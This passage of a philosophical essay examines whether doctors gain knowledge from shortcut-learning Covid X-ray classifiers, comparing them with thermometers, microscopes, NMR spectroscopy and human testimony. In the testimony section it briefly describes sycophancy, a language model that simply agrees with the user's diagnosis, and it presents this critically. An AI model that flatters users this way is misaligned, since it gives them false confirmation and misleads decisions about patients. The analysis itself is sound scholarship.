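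Anna's output also does better than Ben's on Vandenburgh's causal safety. If scars are rare enough to ignore, her output is causally safe however often healthy people get the marker. We can't ignore the scar in Ben's case, because it added to his score. His output is causally safe only if it is also rare enough for something other than illness to lead to the marker. Goldman's causal theory gives a similar result for a doctor who thinks the classifier detected diseased lungs, since that belief is true enough in Anna's case but false in Ben's.

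For Dretske, it matters what the doctor can see. The output "ill" doesn't guarantee illness, because Clare, who is healthy, gets it too. But no healthy patient can score more than 6, so if the screen displayed the total, Anna's 10 would carry the information that she is ill, though Ben's 6 would not carry that information about him.

The doctor could find out which kind of output she has by covering the marker and running the classifier again. For Ben, the output would change to "healthy". The change would show that she can't believe he is ill without knowing how reliably the marker indicates illness, but it wouldn't show that he is healthy.

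### Three doctors and one output

Let's go back to the classifier that uses only the marker, in the version of the clinic where 199 ill patients and one healthy patient have it. Three doctors see the output "ill" for the same patient, who is ill from an infection that made him look very unwell.

**The unaware doctor** has read the test results and assumes that the classifier examines the lungs. Her belief is justified, but whether it counts as knowledge depends on the theory of knowledge. She may meet the safety condition if healthy people could not easily have had the same symptoms, but she does not meet Goldman's requirement that she be right about how the illness led to the output.

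The worried doctor has learned that the classifier uses a marker, but not what the marker means or whether it still goes with illness. The test results support her belief only if her patients resemble the test patients in the ways that affect the classifier's accuracy. When she thought the classifier used the lungs, she could reasonably assume this resemblance, because the disease affects lungs in much the same way everywhere. She has no such reason to think that a mark in the corner of an image means the same thing everywhere.

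Her discovery is an undercutting defeater. It takes away her reason for thinking that the patient is ill but, unlike a negative laboratory test, it isn't evidence that he is healthy. She should stop relying on the output until she finds out more. If she goes on believing it, she doesn't know that the patient is ill, even though he is and the marker still works. She is like Goldman's Jones, who trusted his accurate memories after his parents told him they were false.

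How much justification she loses depends on her other evidence. If the test results came from another hospital, she has little justification left. If they came from this clinic's patients last week, they already reflect how well the marker works here, so she loses much less.

It may seem odd that the worried doctor could lose knowledge by learning something true, while her unaware colleague keeps it. One response is that the unaware doctor never had knowledge. In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that justified true belief is knowledge only if no truth would defeat the justification, and the truth about the marker seems to defeat hers. But it is also true that the marker still goes with illness at this clinic, and learning both truths would restore her justification. If that second truth counts, the unaware doctor can have knowledge while the shortcut works, although she has never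 checked whether it does.

**The informed doctor** has asked the staff how they choose rooms and has checked their recent records. She can reason as follows:

1. The output is "ill", so the image has the marker.
2. The image has the marker, so the staff sent the patient to the separate room.
3. They send people there only if they have symptoms that healthy people almost never have.
4. So the patient is ill.

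She treats the output as evidence of the marker, as a sailor treats the needle as evidence of the air pressure, rather than as a report on the patient's lungs. If she knows the premises and they support the conclusion strongly enough, she can know by inference that the patient is ill. The unaware doctor has the same output but can't make this inference because she doesn't know the premises.

Jaeger notes that, for Dretske, the information a signal carries depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose the one healthy patient with the marker was X-rayed while the ordinary room was closed for repairs. The informed doctor knows that the ordinary room is open today, so she can rule out that exception. Her colleagues can't, even if they know that one "ill" output in 200 is wrong.

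A doctor who had only checked the records would know that the marker goes with illness here, but not why. That may be enough for the moment, since people can learn from a barometer without knowing about air pressure. But if the staff announced a new way of assigning rooms, she wouldn't know to stop trusting the classifier.

Understanding the marker doesn't make it stronger evidence. In the original clinic, 40 of the 230 patients with the marker were healthy. The informed doctor would know exactly why the classifier was right about 83% of these patients, but she would still need another test.

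She would also realise that the output adds little to what she can already see. If she has examined the patient and found him grey and breathless, the marker only shows that the staff noticed the same thing. The unaware doctor counts the same evidence twice, because she thinks the X-ray has confirmed her examination.

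## Comparison with scientific instruments

The informed doctor had to ask the staff about the marker before she could learn anything from it. Most people read a thermometer without asking such questions. They believe that it is 22°C outside, and seem to know this even if they couldn't explain why the mercury rises. The philosopher Ernest Sosa explains such knowledge by the instrument's reliability, and treats knowledge from what other people tell us in a similar way. If reliability is enough, an accurate classifier can give us knowledge just as a thermometer does. But scientists have usually wanted more from an instrument than a good record, though they have often accepted one without a full explanation of how it works.

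### Why people can believe a thermometer

The mercury in a thermometer expands as it gets warmer, so the height of the column depends on the temperature, by a physical law that is the same everywhere. The maker calibrates the thermometer by marking the column's height in melting ice and in boiling water, then dividing the distance between the marks into 100 degrees. A theory of the device also explains its errors. For example, the glass expands too, so thermometers made with different glass can give slightly different readings. Thermometers that work on other principles give nearly the same readings as mercury ones. Someone must have established all this, but it needn't be the person reading the thermometer.

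The Covid classifiers compare badly with scientific instruments on every point. Framing correlated with infection in the training images because of how people had assembled them, not because of any law of nature. An ordinary test compared the classifiers' outputs with the labels on images from the same sources. The error rate from such a test measures how often the classifiers were wrong, but it doesn't show when to expect the next mistake. Other teams' classifiers also did well, but several had learned from similar combinations of images.

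Thermometers once had some of the same weaknesses, though, and people still learned from them.

### Thermometers before the theory of heat

In *Inventing temperature*, Chang examines how scientists tested thermometers without relying on the thermometers themselves. He calls the main difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain that we can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a column of liquid. This requires a law that gives the temperature for each height, but to test the law we would already have to know the temperature.

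The choice of liquid makes a large difference, as these readings from the notes show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0°C | 0°C |
| 25°C | 22°C | 5°C |
| 50°C | 44°C | 26°C |
| 75°C | 70°C | 57°C |
| 100°C | 100°C | 100°C |

The three thermometers agree at the two points where the maker calibrated them and disagree everywhere in between. Makers also had to check the calibration points themselves, because boiling water could serve as a standard only if it always boiled at the same temperature.

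In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to test which fluid made the most accurate thermometer. On his scale water froze at 0 degrees and boiled at 80, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have produced a mixture at 40. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

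In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault devised a test of thermometers that needed almost no theory: thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers did better, as two that Regnault had filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Chang calls this approach minimalist overdetermination, which means measuring the same thing more than once, with as few assumptions as possible, and checking whether the results agree.

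Agreement among thermometers of one type doesn't prove that the type is right. NYU's notes raise the possibility that several types could each pass Regnault's test but disagree with one another. Agreement between different methods is better evidence, even when each method is doubtful. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and Chang judges that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. According to NYU's notes, the main strength of the critics' methods was that they agreed with each other.

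### Microscopes before the theory of diffraction

Hacking makes a similar point in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, where he argues that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. He supposes that nobody understood how a microscope works until 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained that the image depends on diffraction, the way light spreads as it passes fine structures. People had thought that lenses simply bent light to make things look bigger. Hacking holds that, despite this mistake, they were right to believe much of what they had seen.

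Hacking doesn't think early microscope users were right to believe everything they saw. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking considers this sensible, because the microscopes of the time mostly revealed artefacts, features produced by the instrument or the preparation rather than the specimen. In the 1860s scientists were still arguing about whether some globules, which were in fact artefacts, were really present in living material.

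Hacking's first experience in a laboratory shows how microscopists decide such questions. An electron microscope revealed small dots in blood platelets, and his mentor expected to prove that they were artefacts. The researchers mounted slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, so they could find the same part of a cell again. They then stained the slices and looked at them with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light the specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places. The two microscopes rely on physical processes with almost nothing in common, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both had produced the same false pattern. The mentor changed his mind within five minutes, although nobody knew what the dots were.

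Microscope images of the grid can also be checked against the drawing it was made from. The grid's makers draw it large in pen and ink, letters included, and shrink the drawing by photography, so they know what a microscope should show. A dozen kinds of microscope show the pattern they drew.

The argument from coincidence is harder to make for a classifier than for a microscope, because a classifier has only two possible outputs, while a pattern of dots can match or fail to match in many ways. If two devices each output "ill" at random for 20% of patients, they will agree about 68% of the time. Agreement is strong evidence only if it holds over many patients and the devices don't share a source of error. Two classifiers that learned from the same X-rays are more likely to share one than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope are.

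### A thermometer that reads the calendar

Suppose a company sells a "thermometer" that has no sensor, only a clock and a table of seasonal averages. It displays 22°C throughout July. Over 100 July days, its owner counts a reading as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Her neighbour has a cheap mercury thermometer that sometimes sticks.

| | Calendar device | Cheap mercury thermometer |
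|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary days | 92 of 92 | 83 of 92 |
| Correct on heatwave days | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct overall | 92% | 90% |

The calendar device has the better record, but today's temperature has no influence on today's reading, so the device is useless to anyone who wants to know when to check on an elderly relative. It still does well on some of the other tests. The theory of how it works is complete. Any two copies will agree exactly, so it passes Regnault's test better than any real thermometer. It also has a lawlike connection with temperature, because the Earth's orbit determines both the date and the season.

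On an ordinary day, the owner's belief that it is about 22°C is true, but she would have believed the same in a heatwave, so her belief isn't sensitive. Where a heatwave could easily have happened, it isn't safe either. On an island where July days are much alike, her belief might be safe, and if she knew what was inside the device, she could learn from it roughly how warm it was. She would then be applying a generalisation about July, as the informed doctor applied one about the marker, without having measured anything.

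The hip fracture classifier was largely a device of this sort, because it had mostly learned which patients tend to have fractures. Doctors most need help with patients who don't fit that pattern. The marker in the original clinic is a better instrument than the calendar, because a patient's illness affects whether the marker appears.

### Opacity and the missing link

Many people would say the trouble with classifiers is opacity, meaning that users can't follow or survey the steps a system takes to reach its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed the idea for computer simulations. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe the result.

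Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that anyone with access to a deep learning model (a network with many layers of adjustable values, like the Covid classifiers) can read every value and repeat the arithmetic. But people can't state the general rules that the arithmetic amounts to, or say when those rules will work or fail.

But the calendar device is transparent. Its owner can open the case and follow every step, and it still doesn't measure temperature. Many good instruments, on the other hand, were opaque to their users. Duede notes that seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, and that alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. They could learn from these instruments because the telescope's image depended on the planet and the litmus's colour depended on the acid.

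The doctor cannot know that the output is correct because the link to the target is missing, and opacity keeps her from discovering this. If the Covid classifiers' rules had been as easy to read as a table of averages, someone would soon have noticed and rejected the rule about letters in the corner of the image. Opacity also explains why a good record reassures us less for a classifier than for litmus paper. The colour of litmus can depend on little except acidity, while a classifier's output could depend on a great many things in an X-ray.

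### Mitchell's case for using the same norms

Mitchell (2019) argues in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that the norms for judging instruments also apply to machine learning. Some people are reluctant to trust learning systems because these systems find patterns in ways that people don't and perhaps can't. Mitchell replies that the same is true of instruments that scientists trust every day.

Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. Scientists put a protein solution in a strong magnetic field, disturb the atomic nuclei with a radio pulse, and record the signals the nuclei emit as they settle back. They use these signals to work out how the protein's atoms are arranged. Nobody can check the result by looking at the atoms directly. Scientists trust it because they have a theory of how magnetic fields affect nuclei, they can repeat the results, and other methods agree. An attempt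 in 1936 detected no signal, and a success reported in 1941 could not be repeated reliably. Two laboratories obtained the first successful results in 1946. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on dissolved proteins and X-ray studies of crystallised ones could yield similar structures.

Mitchell finds that machine learning researchers already accept these norms. A 2018 article in *Science* reported a "crisis" when some of them couldn't reproduce the benchmark results they wanted to test new programs against. Calling this a crisis makes sense only if researchers think results should be repeatable. She defends the norms but doesn't claim that any particular system meets them.

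Mitchell's norms do help to identify what was wrong with the Covid classifiers. The problem was the theory of the instrument rather than repeatability, since a shortcut can give the same result every time. For machine learning, she has in mind a theory of which learning rules suit which kinds of problem. Such a theory might explain why networks are good at sorting images, but it would not show whether a particular network sorts them by the lungs. The theory of NMR is much more specific, because it describes how the signal depends on the atoms.

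Mitchell also disagrees with Chang about assumptions. She thinks what an experiment assumes matters more than how many assumptions it makes. NMR relies on many assumptions about nuclei in general but none about where the atoms of the protein being studied are, so it can test rival proposals about their positions. Training a Covid classifier on the original images amounts to assuming that an image's source and the patient's infection status go together, and no test on those images can challenge that assumption.

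### Duede's case against

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that the justification is the same as for instruments. He first argues that a good track record is not enough. Training often produces many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common enough to matter but so varied that no test set can include them all.

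The reliability of a physical instrument, such as a Geiger counter, rests on physical laws as well as a track record. At the right voltage, a charged particle passing through the gas in the tube must knock an electron loose, which knocks loose more until there is a measurable charge. Once scientists have found the conditions under which such an instrument works, physical laws ensure that it keeps working under those conditions, even if the scientists don't understand the laws. A deep learning model is a mathematical function, and no law of nature guarantees that it will treat the next image as it treated the last.

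Other instruments carry out a procedure. A computer simulation, for example, approximates the solution to a set of equations. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but scientists know the mathematical principles behind it and when they apply. They know the steps a deep learning model carries out, but lack such principles for it. Duede concludes that belief in a model's reliability doesn't reduce to either sort of belief about instruments, and he argues separately that it doesn't reduce to belief in experts.

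Duede's claim that no direct causal connection with the world produces the output is true of the software considered by itself. But a digital thermometer also contains a formula, which converts a sensor's electrical resistance into a number, and we judge the sensor and the formula together. We can also judge an X-ray machine and a classifier together. Inflamed lungs let fewer X-rays through, the detector records this, and the output may depend on it. According to *Experience generalized*, the authority of observation has always come from an unbroken physical connection like this one, whether or not a human eye is part of it. But the patient's shoulders have an equally unbroken connection with the output. Engineers know what the thermometer's formula does with resistance, while nobody knows what the classifier does with the image, so Duede is right that the two differ, though not because the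 classifier lacks a causal connection with the world.

The disagreement with Mitchell is then smaller than it looks. Duede expects the new kind of justification to come from experiments on the models, and he grants that scientists also use experiments to calibrate some physical instruments. In both cases, scientists should find out what the output depends on. A few experiments are enough for a Geiger counter, given the constancy of nature. A classifier needs many more, and scientists may have to repeat them whenever somebody retrains it.

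### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, attributes the difference to how the instrument gets its scale. In the classical picture, people decide in advance how a reading should relate to the quantity, build a device that implements that relation, and treat departures from it as errors. A learned instrument gets the relation from training. The choice of images, the labels and the measure of error become part of the measuring procedure, although the user seldom sees them. Two systems with the same specification can measure the same quantity differently because their training differed.

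Thermometer makers chose to observe the expansion of a liquid before they fitted a scale to their results, whereas training a classifier determines both which feature to use and how to read it. Thermometers could still be called partly learned, because their makers relied on an observed correlation between mercury and warmth long before anyone could explain it.

This means the error figures have different meanings. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, the user knows roughly how far the reading may be from the temperature. A user who knows that a classifier is 95% accurate still doesn't know whether its output reflects the lungs at all. Žliobaitė argues that in learned instruments, this kind of uncertainty helps to determine what counts as a measurement. She also argues that a single confidence score can hide it by combining the effects of random noise, a poor model and an unfamiliar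 setting. She adds that calibration may show only how such an instrument performs on data like the calibration data.

### When the standards share the shortcut

That limit is severe if the calibration cases contain the shortcut. Suppose the company checks its calendar device against an accurate mercury thermometer, but only on ordinary days. The device will pass no matter how many ordinary days the company adds. Testing a Covid classifier on new images from the original sources is the same kind of check.

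Matched patients and edited X-rays are better standards because they separate the shortcut from the disease, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Thermometer makers can use an easier test, changing the temperature and checking whether the reading changes with it. If a thermometer still displays 22°C in a refrigerator, it isn't measuring the temperature, and the makers can find this out without suspecting that it contains a calendar.

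Since researchers may not infect patients to see whether a classifier's output changes, the closest test would be to X-ray the same people on the same machine and in the same position, once while they were ill and once after their lungs had cleared. A classifier that relied only on fixed features, such as age, sex or scanner type, would give the same output both times, even if nobody had thought to check for those features. The comparison could still miss a shortcut that came and went with the illness, such as a chest drain.

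The labels used in calibration also come from fallible methods that need testing themselves, so the process seems to risk circularity. Regnault faced this problem when he measured the temperature of the thin tubes in his air thermometers with mercury thermometers, the kind he had just discredited. According to NYU's notes, Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, mercury's errors were small at the temperatures involved, and the real test was whether the final readings agreed. Scientists can therefore begin with imperfect standards, as long as the standards don't go wrong in the same way as the device. For example, a laboratory test for the virus is sometimes wrong, but its errors don't depend on the position of the patient's shoulders.

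### Checking a device against itself

Checking a device against its own output does not show that it is reliable. In an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, which works, although she has never checked it. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge is right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

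Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism. If a reliable gauge is enough to give Roxanne knowledge about her fuel, each step of her reasoning looks acceptable, yet she plainly hasn't discovered that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. If we require people to establish a source's reliability first, it is hard to see how anyone could begin to trust their senses, since every check would use them. The requirement is less drastic for gauges and classifiers, because we can find out about fuel and disease in other ways.

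Sosa's work suggests a more moderate response. He holds that a true belief from a reliable ability is enough for a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Roxanne may have animal knowledge of her fuel level without knowing that her gauge is reliable. This distinction alone does not explain where her chain of reasoning goes wrong.

A hospital could unintentionally repeat Roxanne's mistake. Suppose the doctors at the original clinic enter each output in the patient's record as the diagnosis, and an auditor later compares the outputs with the records. The classifier was wrong about 50 of the 1,000 patients, but the audit finds no errors. If the developers then use the records as labels for further training, they will train the classifier to repeat its mistakes. The auditor could instead check a small sample of the outputs with accurate laboratory tests. Of the 230 patients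 with an "ill" output, 40 were healthy, so testing 30 of the 230, chosen at random, would almost certainly have exposed at least one mistake.

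## Comparison with human testimony

Hospitals check their thermometers, but a doctor rarely tests a radiologist before believing her report. If the radiologist correctly reports that a patient has Covid, the doctor will usually know it too. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, and it covers almost everything people learn from being told. A classifier's output resembles a very short report, and a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to write its own, can produce a full page of advice. If doctors can gain knowledge from colleagues whose reasoning they have never examined, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

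### Why people can believe what others tell them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately come from testimony. On this view, you can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because you went to his house on earlier occasions and found the puppy he had described.

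On this account, a classifier can take the speaker's place because its test results are reasons to think it reliable. The doctor usually learns of those results from the researchers, so she also needs her own reasons to trust researchers, but the same is true of most of what she learned at medical school. A language model is harder to assess. Some reductionists ask only for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, and their critics reply that people are far more reliable about their taste in music than about politics. Similarly, a language model's good record on arithmetic is weak evidence that it is reliable about rare diseases, even though it may write about both equally fluently.

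Reductionism also seems to make knowledge too hard to get. Three-year-olds haven't lived long enough to check their parents' track record, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists therefore hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Thomas Reid, an early defender of the view, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when to be suspicious.

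Critics object that this permits gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English, and it seems to say that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it. Seeing a classifier's output without knowing anything about the classifier is more like finding the notebook than asking a stranger for directions. Reid's grounds for trust concern human nature, so they don't extend to a program that learned to match labels.

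Lackey's own view is a compromise in which the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. The doctor who has read good test results for an accurate classifier could meet both conditions, even if the classifier relied on the shoulders.

Defenders of the assurance view think these accounts leave out the relationship between speaker and hearer. When a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she guarantees that it is and invites you to trust her. A guarantee has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it. On this view, the output "Covid" is more like the fingerprint. The classifier can't give a guarantee, though the manufacturer could give one on its behalf.

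The usual objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend and has the same background knowledge as you. Your friend gave the guarantee only to you, yet Evelyn's belief about the shop seems just as good as yours. If so, a hearer doesn't need the guarantee, which is the one thing a classifier can't supply. People who give guarantees may take more care because others will blame them for mistakes, but this makes their words more reliable for eavesdroppers too.

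### Are outputs a kind of testimony?

Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that current systems have no intentions or other mental states, and so can't literally testify. Philosophers have suggested several ways to classify what people learn from them.

In their 2020 chapter *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that work like testimony although no person is speaking. Billy Wheeler, writing the same year, argues that some robots really testify. His reason is that testifiers, unlike instruments, can deceive, and people can design robots to deceive. According to Duede, Sanford Goldberg holds that our justification for trusting other scientists doesn't reduce to our justification for trusting instruments.

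In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) rejects both existing categories, instruments and testimony, for systems that converse. Treating such a system as an instrument ignores that its output is a statement in ordinary language, while treating its output as testimony assumes a human speaker. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) also finds problems with both categories and proposes a classification that doesn't depend on the system's properties.

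*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) introduces another term, "AI-testimony", for output that meets three conditions: it states something, the technology generates and delivers it without another human's direct involvement, and users experience it as similar to what a person would say. A screen showing only the word "Covid" may not meet the last condition. If a language model turned the word into "I'm afraid this patient has Covid", the output would meet all three, but the doctor would have no better grounds for believing it. An output can therefore count as AI-testimony whether or not the doctor gains knowledge from it.

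Bell similarly complains that attempts to invent or revise concepts do little to answer the important questions. He calls systems that play the role of experts "pseudoexperts". He suggests treating them as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are, and reasoning from the similarities and differences.

The comparison with human testimony works well for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a doctor writes, "I think this is Covid. Do you agree?" and the model always agrees. If the doctor's first guesses are right nine times in ten, the model's answers will be too. We would regard a human adviser who did this as useless, however good his record. The model is using the doctor's opinion as a shortcut, so its agreement gives her no further evidence that she is right.

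### The teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

On the transmission view, a hearer can know something from testimony only if the speaker knows it, just as memory can only preserve knowledge you already had. A classifier presumably believes nothing, and so knows nothing. Even if it can take the speaker's place, the view would rule out gaining knowledge from its testimony.

Lackey's best-known counterexample concerns Stella, a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade. She rejects evolution on faith but admits that the evidence overwhelmingly supports it, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe this and seem to know it, although Stella does not believe it herself.

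In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel discuss Paul Faulkner's reply that somebody earlier in the chain must have known, such as whoever taught Stella about evolution. They answer with a longer story. Three religious physicists set out to show that a certain particle, whose existence would contradict their faith, can't be observed. One of them observes it. The other two repeat the experiment, confirm the result and recommend it for publication, but none of the three believes it. Stella then teaches the result to an advanced physics class. Her students can apparently know that the particle exists, although nobody before them in the chain knew it.

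If this is right, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. What Stella tells her students still depends on whether the particle exists, because the experiments would have given a different result if it didn't exist. The output of a classifier that uses the lungs could depend on the facts in the same way, even though the classifier doesn't believe anything.

Unlike a classifier, however, the physicists understand the evidence they refuse to accept. In another of Carter and Nickel's cases, Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats its instructions for fixing the router. Ian doesn't understand the instructions, but Rupert uses them to fix the router. Defenders of the transmission view can say that Ian is only passing on a message, like an answering machine, and that the speaker is the person at the call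 centre. A language model that repeats a sentence from a textbook is in Ian's position, but a classifier's output about a new patient doesn't repeat anyone's diagnosis.

Robert Audi's objection to cases like Stella's is that a teacher who would teach whatever the school required could easily have taught something false. If the children know that the school requires only truths, they can learn from her, but their knowledge then rests partly on what they know about the school. Similarly, the informed doctor at the clinic could learn from the marker because she knew how the staff chose the rooms.

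Goldberg and Charlie Pelling give examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a hearer knows something even though the speaker's own belief is unsafe. This could happen with a classifier if a radiologist examined the lungs after every "ill" output and withdrew it when the lungs looked healthy. The doctor who received the checked result could not easily have been wrong about the patient, even though the classifier could. She would owe most of her knowledge to the radiologist.

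### The radiologist who goes by the ward

Human experts can use shortcuts too. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients on a chest ward have pneumonia. A tired radiologist sees the ward's name on a patient's request form and writes "pneumonia" without looking at the X-ray. The diagnosis is correct, and the patient's doctor believes the report.

The doctor doesn't gain knowledge from what the radiologist wrote, because the radiologist would have written the same about any of the ten patients without pneumonia, and the doctor already knew which ward the patient was on. So the standard is the same for people as for classifiers. In a footnote, Vandenburgh also applies it to people who routinely make claims on statistical grounds, such as someone who assumes that each job is held by a member of the group most likely to hold it. If he hears that a married couple are a nurse and a builder, he will say that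 the wife is the nurse. He will usually be right, but his listeners won't know from him which spouse is the nurse. They wouldn't know it from a language model that answered from the same pattern either.

Vandenburgh says we also shouldn't trust a person who knows what he is talking about 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. If half of what he makes up happened to be true, 95% of his statements would be true, the same as the classifier's accuracy in the original clinic.

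Doctors have good reason to believe radiologists without checking that they look at the X-rays, so treating classifiers differently need not be a double standard. Teachers ask trainee radiologists to point to the signs of disease, and a trainee who had guessed the diagnosis from the patient's ward would have nothing to point to. Training a classifier normally involves no such test, and researchers have repeatedly found classifiers using shortcuts. If an investigation found that half the radiologists in a hospital were guessing from the ward, a doctor who couldn't tell which radiologist had written a report would be like someone looking at the one real barn among the fakes, even if the report came from a careful radiologist.

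A radiologist may also use background information properly. She might see a faint patch, take the patient's fever into account, and report probable pneumonia. Unlike a radiologist who goes by the patient's ward, she has examined the patch and can explain how much the fever influenced her. A doctor who has already counted the fever as evidence can then avoid counting it twice.

### Experts and their reasons

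Duede's account of experts centers on being able to ask them for an explanation. A scientist who makes a claim is responsible for giving the evidence and reasoning behind it, which other scientists can assess. They can't assess every claim this way, so they often rely on indirect reasons. A physicist who can't follow a proof may believe the theorem because a respected mathematician wrote the proof and others reviewed it. But as John Hardwig pointed out in 1985, the chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

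Duede argues that belief in deep learning models can't have this sort of support. Even if a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can assess them. A saliency map only estimates how the output would change if the image were slightly different, whereas we can usually learn a mathematician's reasons without estimating how she would have answered another question.

A language model can state reasons in words, which makes it look more like an expert. Its explanation might have little to do with how it reached the answer, but people can be wrong about their own reasoning too. It matters more whether the hearer can check the reasons independently. If a mathematician thought of a theorem in a dream, her proof could still establish it. If a language model says that there is a cloudy patch at the base of the left lung, the doctor can look at the X-ray and know about the patch from seeing it, however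 the model produced the sentence. If she can't check the explanation, she needs a reason to believe it, just as she does with the model's answer.

### Mistakes no expert would make

People also make familiar mistakes. Humphreys, the philosopher who developed the idea of opacity, imagines a man called Roger who identifies cubes in photographs and is almost always right, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should reduce our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well justified.

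In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) define a strange error as one that results from an input change people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Some adversarial examples cause strange errors. In one case, a network classified an almost invisibly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also happen with unaltered photographs.

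Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that how well an answer is justified depends on the nature and size of its source's mistakes, as well as their number. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI system that is right in 990. The oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the system says she isn't. On a simple reliabilist view, which only counts mistakes, the system's answer is better justified. We can usually ignore the nature and size of people's mistakes, because we make the same kinds ourselves and know roughly what to expect.

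The totals are less decisive than they look, even without strange errors. If the oncologist and the system make mistakes independently, the system will be right in about 84% of their disagreements, not 99%.

Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't unique to machines. Mistaking a papier-mâché front for a barn also seems strange if we think about what the two are made of. He concludes, as he does about deliberate attacks, that the probability of meeting such errors matters, not their nature. But the nature of a mistake can be evidence of how probable such mistakes are. Calling a cube a hippopotamus suggests that Roger doesn't identify things by their shape, so his good record may not continue with new photographs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also argue that nobody can yet predict what strange errors will look like, which makes it hard to estimate how probable they are in a new setting.

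Humphreys suggests accepting a model as reliable only if none of its possible outputs is too far from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing could establish this, and that the rule might lead us to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one whose mistakes seem more natural.

They also doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases might report meningitis when the patient has a brain tumour, but "Covid" is an ordinary diagnosis for a chest X-ray. Only the causes of the Covid classifiers' mistakes were strange, such as a letter in the corner of the image. This makes the mistakes harder to catch than an absurd output, which a doctor would notice.

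### Who can answer for the output?

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) is about research teams rather than single hearers. No member of a large team can check all of its work, so scientists have to trust each other in a moral sense, which is more than relying on a tool. They trust their colleagues not to be careless or invent results, and they limit the risk through training, peer review and records that others can inspect.

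Koskinen reconstructs a view on which scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. She argues that opaque AI systems don't meet this condition, because the system can't take responsibility and no person fully grasps how it works, so scientists have nobody to trust in the required way. She concludes that the accepted account of trust among scientists doesn't cover science that relies on these systems, but not that such science is always wrong.

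In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) points out that many systems used in science aren't opaque, and that simple models often predict as well as complex ones. His main objection is that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents can't follow the processes in their three-year-old's brain, but they are usually liable for the damage the child does. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, and may sincerely give reasons that didn't lead them to their conclusion. If responsibility required complete understanding, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own work. Peters proposes that developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

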